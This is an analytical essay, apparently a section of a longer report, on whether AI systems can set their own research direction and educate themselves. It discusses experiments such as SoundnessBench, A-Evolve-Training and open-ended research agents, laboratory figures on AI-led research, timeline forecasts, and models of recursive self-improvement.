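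They tested transfer to another task in robotics, with a curriculum instead of an evolving evaluator. Agents designed rewards to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk, while the software placed growing obstacles in its path. The agents then had to design rewards for jumping, which they had not practised. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, and three of the five without them did. The average score was 19 per cent higher with obstacles, but five searches of each kind are too few to be sure of the size of the effect.

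This system comes closest to taking over the evaluator's role from people. It also meets Zenil and colleagues' condition for systems that revise their own standards, because it does not control the examples with known answers. For the same reason, it can get better at applying human judgments of what makes a good proof or paper, but it cannot conclude that those judgments are mistaken.

### Letting the model choose its own method

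All three of these machines follow a loop that people designed, in which the software picks a parent, changes it, tests the result and repeats. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, August 2026) examines whether a strong model still needs such a loop. One model, the optimiser, had to improve a written skill for another model to use. In the free version of the experiment, the optimiser could decide when to run a test, what to rewrite, whether to go back to an earlier draft and when to stop.

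Xue and Yang compared this with two fixed methods, SkillOpt and GEPA. SkillOpt works in set stages, allows only small edits and keeps only those that raise the score. GEPA evolves a population of drafts. Every method had the same starting skill, data and spending limit, and Xue and Yang scored the final skills on questions the optimiser never saw.

With GPT-5.5 as the optimiser, the free version won 12 of 14 comparisons, tied one and lost one by 0.21 points. Some of the wins were small. It beat SkillOpt by four questions out of 172 on a set of office questions, and its largest win over SkillOpt was by 23 out of 124, in mathematics. It typically used about a third of the tokens that SkillOpt's budget allowed for test runs.

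Xue and Yang also had GPT-5.5 rewrite the skill once without testing. The result was worse than the free version in all four cases, and in mathematics it was worse than the original skill. This supports the explanation that agents in SkillsBench wrote poor skills because they wrote them before getting feedback.

The free version did much worse with weaker optimisers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, used the finished skill. With the original skill, the model scored 30.6 per cent in mathematics and 66.9 per cent in question answering.

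| Optimiser | Mathematics, free choice | Mathematics, SkillOpt | Question answering, free choice | Question answering, SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | No valid action | 55.6 | No valid action | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2 | 58.9 | 68.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 75.1 | 72.2 |

The smallest optimiser could not work without fixed stages, and the middle one did better with them. Only GPT-5.5 did better when it chose its own steps. The final questions came from the same benchmarks as the practice material, so the scores show only that the skills worked on new questions of a familiar kind. Even when the optimiser chose its own steps, Xue and Yang set the goal, the budget and the marking.

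Premise 3 says that larger models and more training do not give a system the ability to revise its own standard. The results still count against a broader version of the premise, which extends it to the ability to organise learning in general. The same method and instructions failed with one model and succeeded with a more capable one. The experiments do not show whether the ability to question a goal would also appear in this way, because none of them gave a system an opportunity to question its goal.

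## Choosing which questions to study

Researchers often decide that a problem matters less than they had thought, abandon it, and take up another. In AI research, these choices directly affect self-education, because a system that chose what to study about training would also influence what it or its successors learned next.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* compares the work of its Claude models with the stages of a career. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a button. With experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and choose the method themselves. The most senior employees decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic thinks that Claude can now often find its own method, but that people still have better judgment about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give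 up on an approach.

### What setting a direction involves

Suppose a team wants language models to make fewer arithmetic mistakes. One member proposes training a model on longer worked solutions, and the others have to judge whether the experiment could show that this helps. Another asks whether the mistakes come from the way the model splits long numbers into tokens, a question nobody had considered. Two years later the scores are still rising, but every model now has a calculator, and someone has to notice that the project is no longer worth pursuing.

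In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a proposed direction from generating one. Researchers can test judgment as they test other skills, by collecting proposals and expert verdicts on them. Generating a direction is much harder to test, because no collection of proposals includes the ones nobody has thought of. The survey groups noticing that a question is no longer worth studying with generating new ones. But a system might recognise that a project should be dropped without having any idea what to do instead.

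Better evaluators don't solve this problem, because they only assess work on a question that has already been chosen, and they may make it worse. Chen and colleagues cite a position paper warning that automated scientists are prone to the McNamara fallacy, which is to focus on what can be measured and neglect what is important. An agent on the arithmetic team would have a score for every new training method but not for the suggestion that the team should stop.

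### Judging research proposals

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise a flawed research plan before anyone spends money on it. They started from 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers give each paper a separate score for soundness. They kept papers whose reviewers were confident and largely agreed, and dropped those with middling soundness scores. This left 1,099 papers, 641 with high scores and 458 with low ones. A language model then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results.

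Twelve models had to classify each plan as sound or flawed and explain why. With a standard prompt, they approved 74.0 per cent of the flawed plans on average. Ho and colleagues then used a strict prompt, telling the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong. This cut the approval of flawed plans to 19.9 per cent, but the models also rejected most of the sound ones.

| Model and prompt | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | Difference |
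|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Average of twelve, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |
| GPT-4o, standard | 98.9% | 94.5% | 4.4 points |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 39.2 points |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 25.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 38.6 points |

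The difference in the last column is a rough measure of judgment, and it would be zero for a model that approved every plan or chose at random. On average, the strict prompt made the models approve fewer plans but did not make them better at telling sound plans from flawed ones. Suppose a laboratory has 100 plans, half of them sound. With the standard prompt, the average model would approve 46 sound plans and 37 flawed ones, so nearly half of the approved experiments would be wasted. With the strict prompt, it would approve 18 sound plans and 10 flawed ones, and the laboratory would lose the other 32 sound plans.

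The labels are imperfect because the conference reviewers read whole papers, so some plans may have scored badly because of results the models never saw. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same information the models had. The models still approved 64.8 per cent of the plans these researchers judged flawed. However, only one researcher judged each plan, so some of the remaining disagreement may reflect ordinary differences between experts.

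The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 separated sound from flawed plans far better than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro (22 points against 12). Twelve models are too few to establish a trend, but these comparisons suggest that models get better at judging proposals as their other abilities improve.

### A system that stopped trusting its own metric

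Noticing that a measure has stopped being useful is harder to test, but one automated system appears to have done it without help. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) describe how agents ran the post-training (the stages after pre-training) of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention. They entered the result in an NVIDIA competition in which all entrants train the same starting model to solve logic puzzles.

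The campaign had four rounds, each with the same steps.

1. Eight agents each received a copy of a training setup that people had checked. One ran it unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as the mix of data or the training schedule.
2. Each agent edited the code and data, trained a model, fixed whatever broke and tested the result.
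3. A collector agent summarised all eight results and added the scores from the competition's public leaderboard.
4. A "meta agent" rewrote the search instructions for the next round, including a growing list of ideas that were not worth further spending.

The agents kept no memory between rounds and started each one from the original setup, so successful settings carried over only through the instructions. An earlier design, in which specialised agents passed unfinished work to one another like a human team, failed because unnoticed changes built up along with the intended ones.

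| Round | Score on the system's internal test | Score on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry had 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries in early June 2026. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mostly by improving on equation puzzles, where the model had been weakest, but the leaderboard score hardly changed. When an agent gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent then revised its instructions, asking for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, and telling the agents to distrust internal gains that did not appear on the leaderboard.

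Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery and not just optimisation, since the system changed what it counted as evidence. But the meta agent worked under fixed rules that it could not edit. Under these rules, the leaderboard was already authoritative, and the agent had to treat a gap between the two scores as a signal. People had therefore told the system what the stand-in was for before it noticed that the stand-in had stopped working. Comparing the scores could lead it to change its methods, but nothing in the comparison would lead it to ask whether the leaderboard result was worth pursuing.

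This is still more than most automated systems have done, and people running long projects often fail to do it. But the evidence comes from a single campaign, as Shi and colleagues stress, and the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01 after the change of strategy. They also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results at those sizes to compare with.

Later work has automated the same job more effectively without giving the AI more control over the direction of the work. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) outperformed every automated system it was compared with on four small base models, scoring 35.66 on one of them against 31.91 for the strongest rival. It too aimed to raise scores on a benchmark that people had chosen.

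### Agents with an open research question

Both of these training systems could check whether an idea had worked by looking up a number, but much research has no such number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from papers that human researchers had not yet made public. One was about the structure of the personas a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have shifted beyond what a model can handle. The agents could not look up the answers, and the original researchers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

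Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The researchers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents did worse at deciding which ideas to keep. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. Within 14 hours, the agent studying tables had rejected all six approaches it considered, based on small tests with artificial data. Although it had 110 hours left, it didn't start again but wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. The researcher who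 graded the paper called the argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

So the agents gave up their ambitious ideas on very little evidence, then kept weak ones even after much evidence had accumulated against them. They had another language model review their drafts, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, such as the reliance on hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have passed the question to a new agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. Chen and colleagues cite work that points to a similar problem, in which records of earlier failures helped agents work faster but also kept some capable agents from going beyond the limits of the previous attempt.

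Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the AI reviewers were better at recognising good research than the agents were at producing it. If so, developers could train agents using such reviewers' judgements as the reward. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. In SoundnessBench, GPT-5.4 with the strict prompt rejected all 641 sound plans, so it would have rejected the plans for these two papers as well.

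Two research questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own favourite approach to each question. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The human researchers had spent months on their papers, but the agents left more than half of their model budget unused, so a lack of resources does not explain the outcome.

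The core team acknowledges that it doubts runaway self-improvement is imminent, and that this could have affected the design. As a precaution, it asked twelve collaborators for predictions before the experiment. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance of at least a weak acceptance. Most also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which did not happen. The team then also repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent improved on the first run by finding a realistic dataset, but otherwise failed in much the same way. It used its whole budget in just over two days, most of it before testing any idea at scale.

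Anthropic reports a much more successful project, in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents proposed and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The most obvious difference from the two rejected papers is that the agents could always measure how close they were to the goal. They could abandon an idea when the score fell, so they did not need good judgment about when to give up on it.

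### What the laboratories measure

Few outsiders can see how much of an AI company's research its own models do, so the companies' reports are important evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of cases, Claude did at least large parts of the work under close direction. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

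The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic calculated these figures. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree with 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the tasks on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

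The figures measure what people delegate, which depends only partly on what Claude can do. If staff start to check an agent's work once a day instead of once an hour, its tasks may move up the scale without any improvement in the model. A threshold can also make gradual change look sudden. If most tasks were just below "leads" in February, a small improvement could have raised a quarter of them to that level by August.

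Using Claude as the grader adds another uncertainty, because Claude might overrate the contribution of models like itself, and a second Claude might make the same mistake. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, so the index is better for comparing months than for establishing that the true share is 26 per cent. Outsiders could reduce the uncertainty by grading a sample of the tasks themselves. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has proposed having a third party validate such figures and plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have.

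Even a perfectly accurate index would not show who sets the direction. If a person decides to build a smaller model and agents carry out the other 99 tasks involved, the agents have led 99 per cent of the tasks even though the person alone chose the aim.

Anthropic's other figures vary widely depending on what is measured. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. These figures can all be roughly right. If coding takes up half of a project's time and becomes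 eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. As coding takes less time, deciding what to do and interpreting the results take up a larger share of the project.

Anthropic also tried to measure judgment directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from the best model of November 2025 as better 51 per cent of the time, and the answer from the best model of April 2026 as better 64 per cent of the time.

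Anthropic makes clear that these percentages do not mean Claude has better judgment than the researchers. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well four times out of five, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a test includes only the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will still choose well at four fifths of them and look much better, although the two are equally good. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because every model faced the same moments. But with 129 moments, each percentage could be off by about 8 points through chance alone, and Claude was again the judge. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that a person had already decided to pursue.

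OpenAI has made a similar claim about its own systems. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said that by its own measurements it had achieved an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The intern works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In July OpenAI had also said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card, the technical document published with the release.

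The two companies' accounts are consistent with the experiments on who chooses the questions. Neither company claims that its models decide what to study, although both have commercial reasons to advertise how much their models can do.

### Whether research taste is one more skill

Research taste is researchers' term for the ability to pick good problems and promising approaches. Anthropic's more optimistic view is that models will acquire it as they acquired other abilities that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny. But Anthropic also says it is unclear whether today's training methods could produce such judgment, and that it might require a new kind of architecture.

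Training could plausibly supply taste, because much of taste is prediction. An experienced supervisor can often foresee that an experiment will be inconclusive, or that a modest-looking question will lead to ten others. Developers can later check such predictions against what happened, so they can in principle train a model on them. Anthropic's test of next steps already has most of what this requires: a record of the work up to a decision, an alternative choice, and a judge with access to the outcome. Chen and colleagues also cite work that offers the beginning of a theory. It defines an interesting task as one likely to lead to shorter descriptions of what is known. This resembles the learning progress that curious robots use as a reward, except that a system using this definition has to forecast progress instead of measuring it afterwards.

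The practical obstacle is a shortage of feedback. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems in a day, whereas the agents in A-Evolve-Training tested 28 changes in several weeks. Also, usually nobody finds out what an abandoned direction would have produced. Published papers are a poor substitute for experience because they leave out most failed experiments and rejected hypotheses. AI companies may be better placed than anyone to fill this gap. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and agents can record every dead end, which few human scientists do.

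The two rejected papers are the best evidence for the alternative. More reasoning improved the agents' writing and use of the literature, but the same failures appeared with or without it, and in models from two companies. Kirgis and colleagues mention a related result in which leading models wrote down the lessons of each round of a complex board game but played no better after 30 games. Still, nothing suggests that anyone had trained the agents' models on week-long projects or rewarded them for starting again at the right moment, so their failures may reflect a lack of practice. The paper's contributors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early conclusions.

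Comparing successive generations of models would help to settle the matter. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring how much evidence a system needs before it gives up an objective that a change in its surroundings has made pointless. If newer models needed steadily less evidence, without special training for the test, taste would look like one more skill. If the amount stayed level while scores in coding and mathematics kept rising, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. SoundnessBench offers some early support for the optimistic view, but only for judging proposals, which is the part of direction-setting that is easiest to score.

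Training could give a model taste in this sense while people still set its overall aim. A company could reward a model for predicting which experiments will lead to more capable models, and the model might become better at this than any human researcher. It would then choose its questions, drop stale ones and surprise its developers, but it would still be using a standard they gave it. Premise 2, that present methods optimise a standard people set, would still be true of this system.

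Human researchers sometimes reject the standard itself. Ghaffary reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Whether or not he was right, he had judged the purpose of the work. A model rewarded for choosing experiments that produce more capable models would get no reward for reaching the same conclusion.

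## Whether present limits mean the prospect is distant

No known system has set its own direction for learning, although several have taken over the data, the tasks or part of the marking. This is the basis for the argument that self-educating AI is a distant prospect, but it does not show how long systems will lack the ability. Engineers have been trying to build a commercial fusion power station since the 1950s, whereas the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games with unstated goals, rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months of 2026.

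Premise 4, that no known method lets a system revise its own standard, describes what researchers know today. To get from there to "distant", a defender also needs a claim about how fast new methods arrive. Suppose that one method is missing and that researchers have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any year. The chance that they have found it after *n* years is

$$P(n) = 1 - 0.9^{\,n}$$

which first exceeds one half when *n* is 7. The wait grows quickly if more than one method is missing.

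| What is missing | Years until success is more likely than not, at 10% a year for each method | At 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One method | 7 | 4 |
| Three methods that researchers can look for at the same time | 15 | 8 |
| Three methods, each of which depends on the one before | 27 | 14 |

These chances are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But most disagreements about timing are about how many methods are missing, whether they depend on one another, and how quickly researchers will find them.

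### Reasons to expect a long wait

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). If he is right, reaching it will require another approach, but that doesn't tell us how long the other approach would take. LeCun, Dupoux and Malik have proposed a design of their own, and they think fully autonomous, broad learning is probably decades away. Part of the difficulty is the cost of simulating whole lifetimes of learning, but computing is getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Cheaper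 computing would not, however, supply the realistic simulators that the design also needs.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) is about a decade away. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*, he points out that models do not retain what users teach them. He thinks such problems are solvable but hard, and his estimate is an intuition based on long experience in the field. People did nearly all the research during those years, so the estimate could be too long if AI now speeds up the work. It could also be too short if researchers solved the easier problems first.

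Zenil and colleagues proved that a model trained only to copy its own output does not improve. Their claim about timing is conditional, since their title says that self-improvement is "not near without symbolic model synthesis" (building and testing explicit theories or programs). They point out that models can now produce candidate proofs, molecules and designs very easily, so the hard part is now deciding which ones are good. They also require that a better system be better at producing its successor. Yet they say that developers of frontier systems are already adopting model synthesis. If so, its absence from older models is weak evidence of a long delay.

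In an interview with Der Spiegel (2026), a researcher named Yang gave two reasons why today's systems fall short. First, people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, whereas a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would divide the work into smaller tasks itself. Second, models are poor at evaluating their own results, so developers have to check the code that models write. Both weaknesses are matters of degree. GPT-5.5 chose its own steps when it improved written skills for another model, and it did better that way than when it followed a fixed procedure. Even Yang's ideal system would get its overall aim from a person, so it would not fully educate itself.

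These sceptics name different gaps: the architecture, lasting memory, explicit theories and self-evaluation. If these are separate problems that researchers must solve in order, the wait could be long. But they may overlap, and one new method might then close several gaps. For instance, a system that tested explicit theories against evidence would already be evaluating its own results. Nobody has shown whether the problems are separate or overlap.

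The history of AI gives some support to caution, because researchers have often promised too much. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recalls that the resulting "AI winters", when the field lost its reputation, made academics wary of speculation. But he thinks researchers can also expect too little, because intelligence has repeatedly turned out to differ from what people expected. Before deep learning, this meant that methods disappointed them, but recently some methods have worked much better than expected. He adds that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure will stay out of reach for long.

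### Reasons to expect a short one

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues argued that "the ingredients are now in place" for AI that is open-ended to human observers. Earlier programs could generate endless variations but had trouble producing ones that people would find both new and interesting. Foundation models have learned from human writing what people find interesting, and they can also vary existing examples, so they could both propose variations and select among them in an evolutionary search. Hughes and colleagues also want such a system to create its own explanations and refute them using a source of evidence. This is close to what Zenil and colleagues say is missing, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much of what is required already exists.

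For Hughes and colleagues, success would be a general system that keeps making discoveries people find new and can learn from. It could spend decades doing this in medicine or materials science, pursuing an aim people set. Later experiments also suggest that one of the ingredients was less ready than they thought, since language models given an ordinary prompt in 2026 still approved most of the flawed research plans in SoundnessBench.

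David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a different case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience instead of human data, and they think current technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for this. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. If a user asked to get fitter, the agent's reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination over time.

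An agent of this kind would choose many of its own activities, judge its progress by results in the world and keep what it learned for years. Its reward could change over time, but the changes would follow the user's satisfaction, so the agent would be revising its standard on the user's behalf. Silver and Sutton would count it as a success if agents surpassed human ability through experience, whether or not the agents chose their own aims.

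Genewein and colleagues base their case on growth in resources. They estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as effective. Together these multiply "effective compute" by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in three years. They think AGI may arrive "perhaps within the next decade or less", and consider four ways it might then lead to superintelligence, a system more capable than large organisations of people: further scaling, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI.

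More computing power brings a model closer to a fixed target but does not change the target, so on its own it does not answer premise 3. But researchers with a thousand times the computing power can also test many more ideas for new methods, which could shorten the wait. Genewein and colleagues say the current paradigm may equally well reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

Some companies now pursue self-improving AI as their main business. Conitzer names one, Recursive, whose stated aim is "safe, self-improving superintelligence that expands the boundaries of human possibility". The company would succeed if its systems became superhuman by improving themselves, and its statement implies that this improvement would benefit humans. The existence of such companies shows that investors will fund attempts at self-improving AI, but it is much weaker evidence that those attempts will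 work.

In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a road map called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes its stages. At first, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers wrote. Then it chooses how to improve itself. In later stages, it works out what information or experience it needs and adapts after release. In the last stage, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. An improvement counts only if it outlasts a single task and passes to successor systems. The researchers expect software engineering to advance more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, and give no timetable. The road map has not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*.

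Other researchers have begun to use the scale. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable robot skills, places its own system at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth. The middle of the scale matters here because choosing what experience to acquire is an important part of self-education. But the top level concerns better methods of improvement, and a system could reach it while its builders still decided what it should improve at.

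### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts about AI predict many different events, even when they use the same words. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, two economists list three meanings of "recursive self-improvement". Some people mean any feedback from AI to AI development, which has existed for years. Others reserve the term for faster-than-exponential growth, and still others for a process with no human involvement.

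Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given one of the shortest timelines. He put a 60 per cent chance on there being, by the end of 2028, "an AI system powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor", as quoted by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He put the chance by 2027 at about 30 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (May 2026).

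In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The survey's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a forecasting website, defines its two kinds of general AI by lists of tests. The table gives Metaculus's forecasts from late July 2026.

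| Source | Event | Date or chance | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | Who chooses the research aims |
| Clark, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues | AI that could build its own successor | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | Whether the AI decides what the successor is for |
| METR's 2025 survey, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | Effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Everything except speed |
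| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Goals other than passing set tests |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Goals other than passing set tests |
| Karpathy | AGI | About a decade away | Whether AGI would revise its own aims |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 | Aims beyond those of the job |
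| Dupoux and colleagues | Fully autonomous, broad learning | Probably decades | A learner that rejects the standard people gave it |

None of these forecasts is about when a system will set its own direction for learning. The last row comes closest, but it is a general judgment without a probability, and the learner in the proposed design would still have a fitness function that people wrote.

Clark's event could happen without self-direction. A company could ask an AI to build a successor that scores higher on a given set of tests, and the AI could do all the work without questioning the tests. His forecast is more useful as a guide to how fast research might go afterwards. If thousands of automated researchers started looking for the methods missing today, the annual chance of finding each one could rise sharply.

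The Forecasting Research Institute's event involves more direction-setting, because some professionals, such as professors, choose their own questions. AI that outperformed the best of them would presumably need good research taste. But the event also requires AI to excel at law, accountancy and every other mainly non-physical occupation. A system could direct its own education in biology long before that, just as a child can direct hers without outperforming any professional. The 2050 date could therefore be much too late for a narrow self-educating system, and may be too late even for the event itself. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

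The Metaculus events are a poor substitute because they depend on success at tests whose content people chose in advance. Forecasts that extend the trend in how long a task AI can complete are also a poor substitute. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. A model that completes a month-long assignment has shown persistence and skill, but someone else gave it the assignment.

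The 2028 and 2050 forecasts thus differ both because people are predicting different things and because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. Someone could consistently expect AI to automate AI research in 2028 and to surpass professionals in every such occupation in 2050.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI makes AI research more productive, better AI could lead to faster research, which could lead to still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would make progress accelerate even if developers added no more staff or computing power. In a simplified version of their model, the condition is

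$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this term to 1. The last term measures how much capability improves when algorithms become more efficient. They estimate it at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle term is the increase in research effort from one more point on the index. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

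Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues assumed no benefit at the start of the period. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Sustaining an acceleration would have required 15 per cent a point, which would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. The feedback was therefore too weak, although they think it is getting stronger.

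This result is fragile. The fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, and people's work is only one input to research, so the true increase may be well below 9 per cent. But the paper also cites an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. With that figure, the formula's threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent estimate. The average over 16 points could also hide a much stronger effect in the latest models. In the note for METR, Cunningham and a co-author say they "cannot rule out" an extended and rapid acceleration.

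Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition in a different way. He defines a reproduction number like the one for infectious diseases,

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

where *a* is the boost that an improvement in AI gives to later research, χ is the share of the boost that survives testing and development, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose an improvement could make research 10 per cent more productive, but only 60 per cent of that benefit reaches the next system, while the next improvement is 8 per cent harder to find. Then ℛ is 0.75, and the effect fades over successive generations. If better testing let 90 per cent of the benefit through, ℛ would be about 1.13 and the effect would grow.

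The baseline speed of research does not appear in this formula. Large budgets can produce rapid progress without self-amplification, and a system can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, so the pace of progress alone does not show whether the process is self-amplifying. Companies also learn from one another, so two laboratories can cross the threshold together even if neither would alone. If each has a reproduction number of 0.8 from its own work and gets another 0.3 from the other's, the combined number is 1.1.

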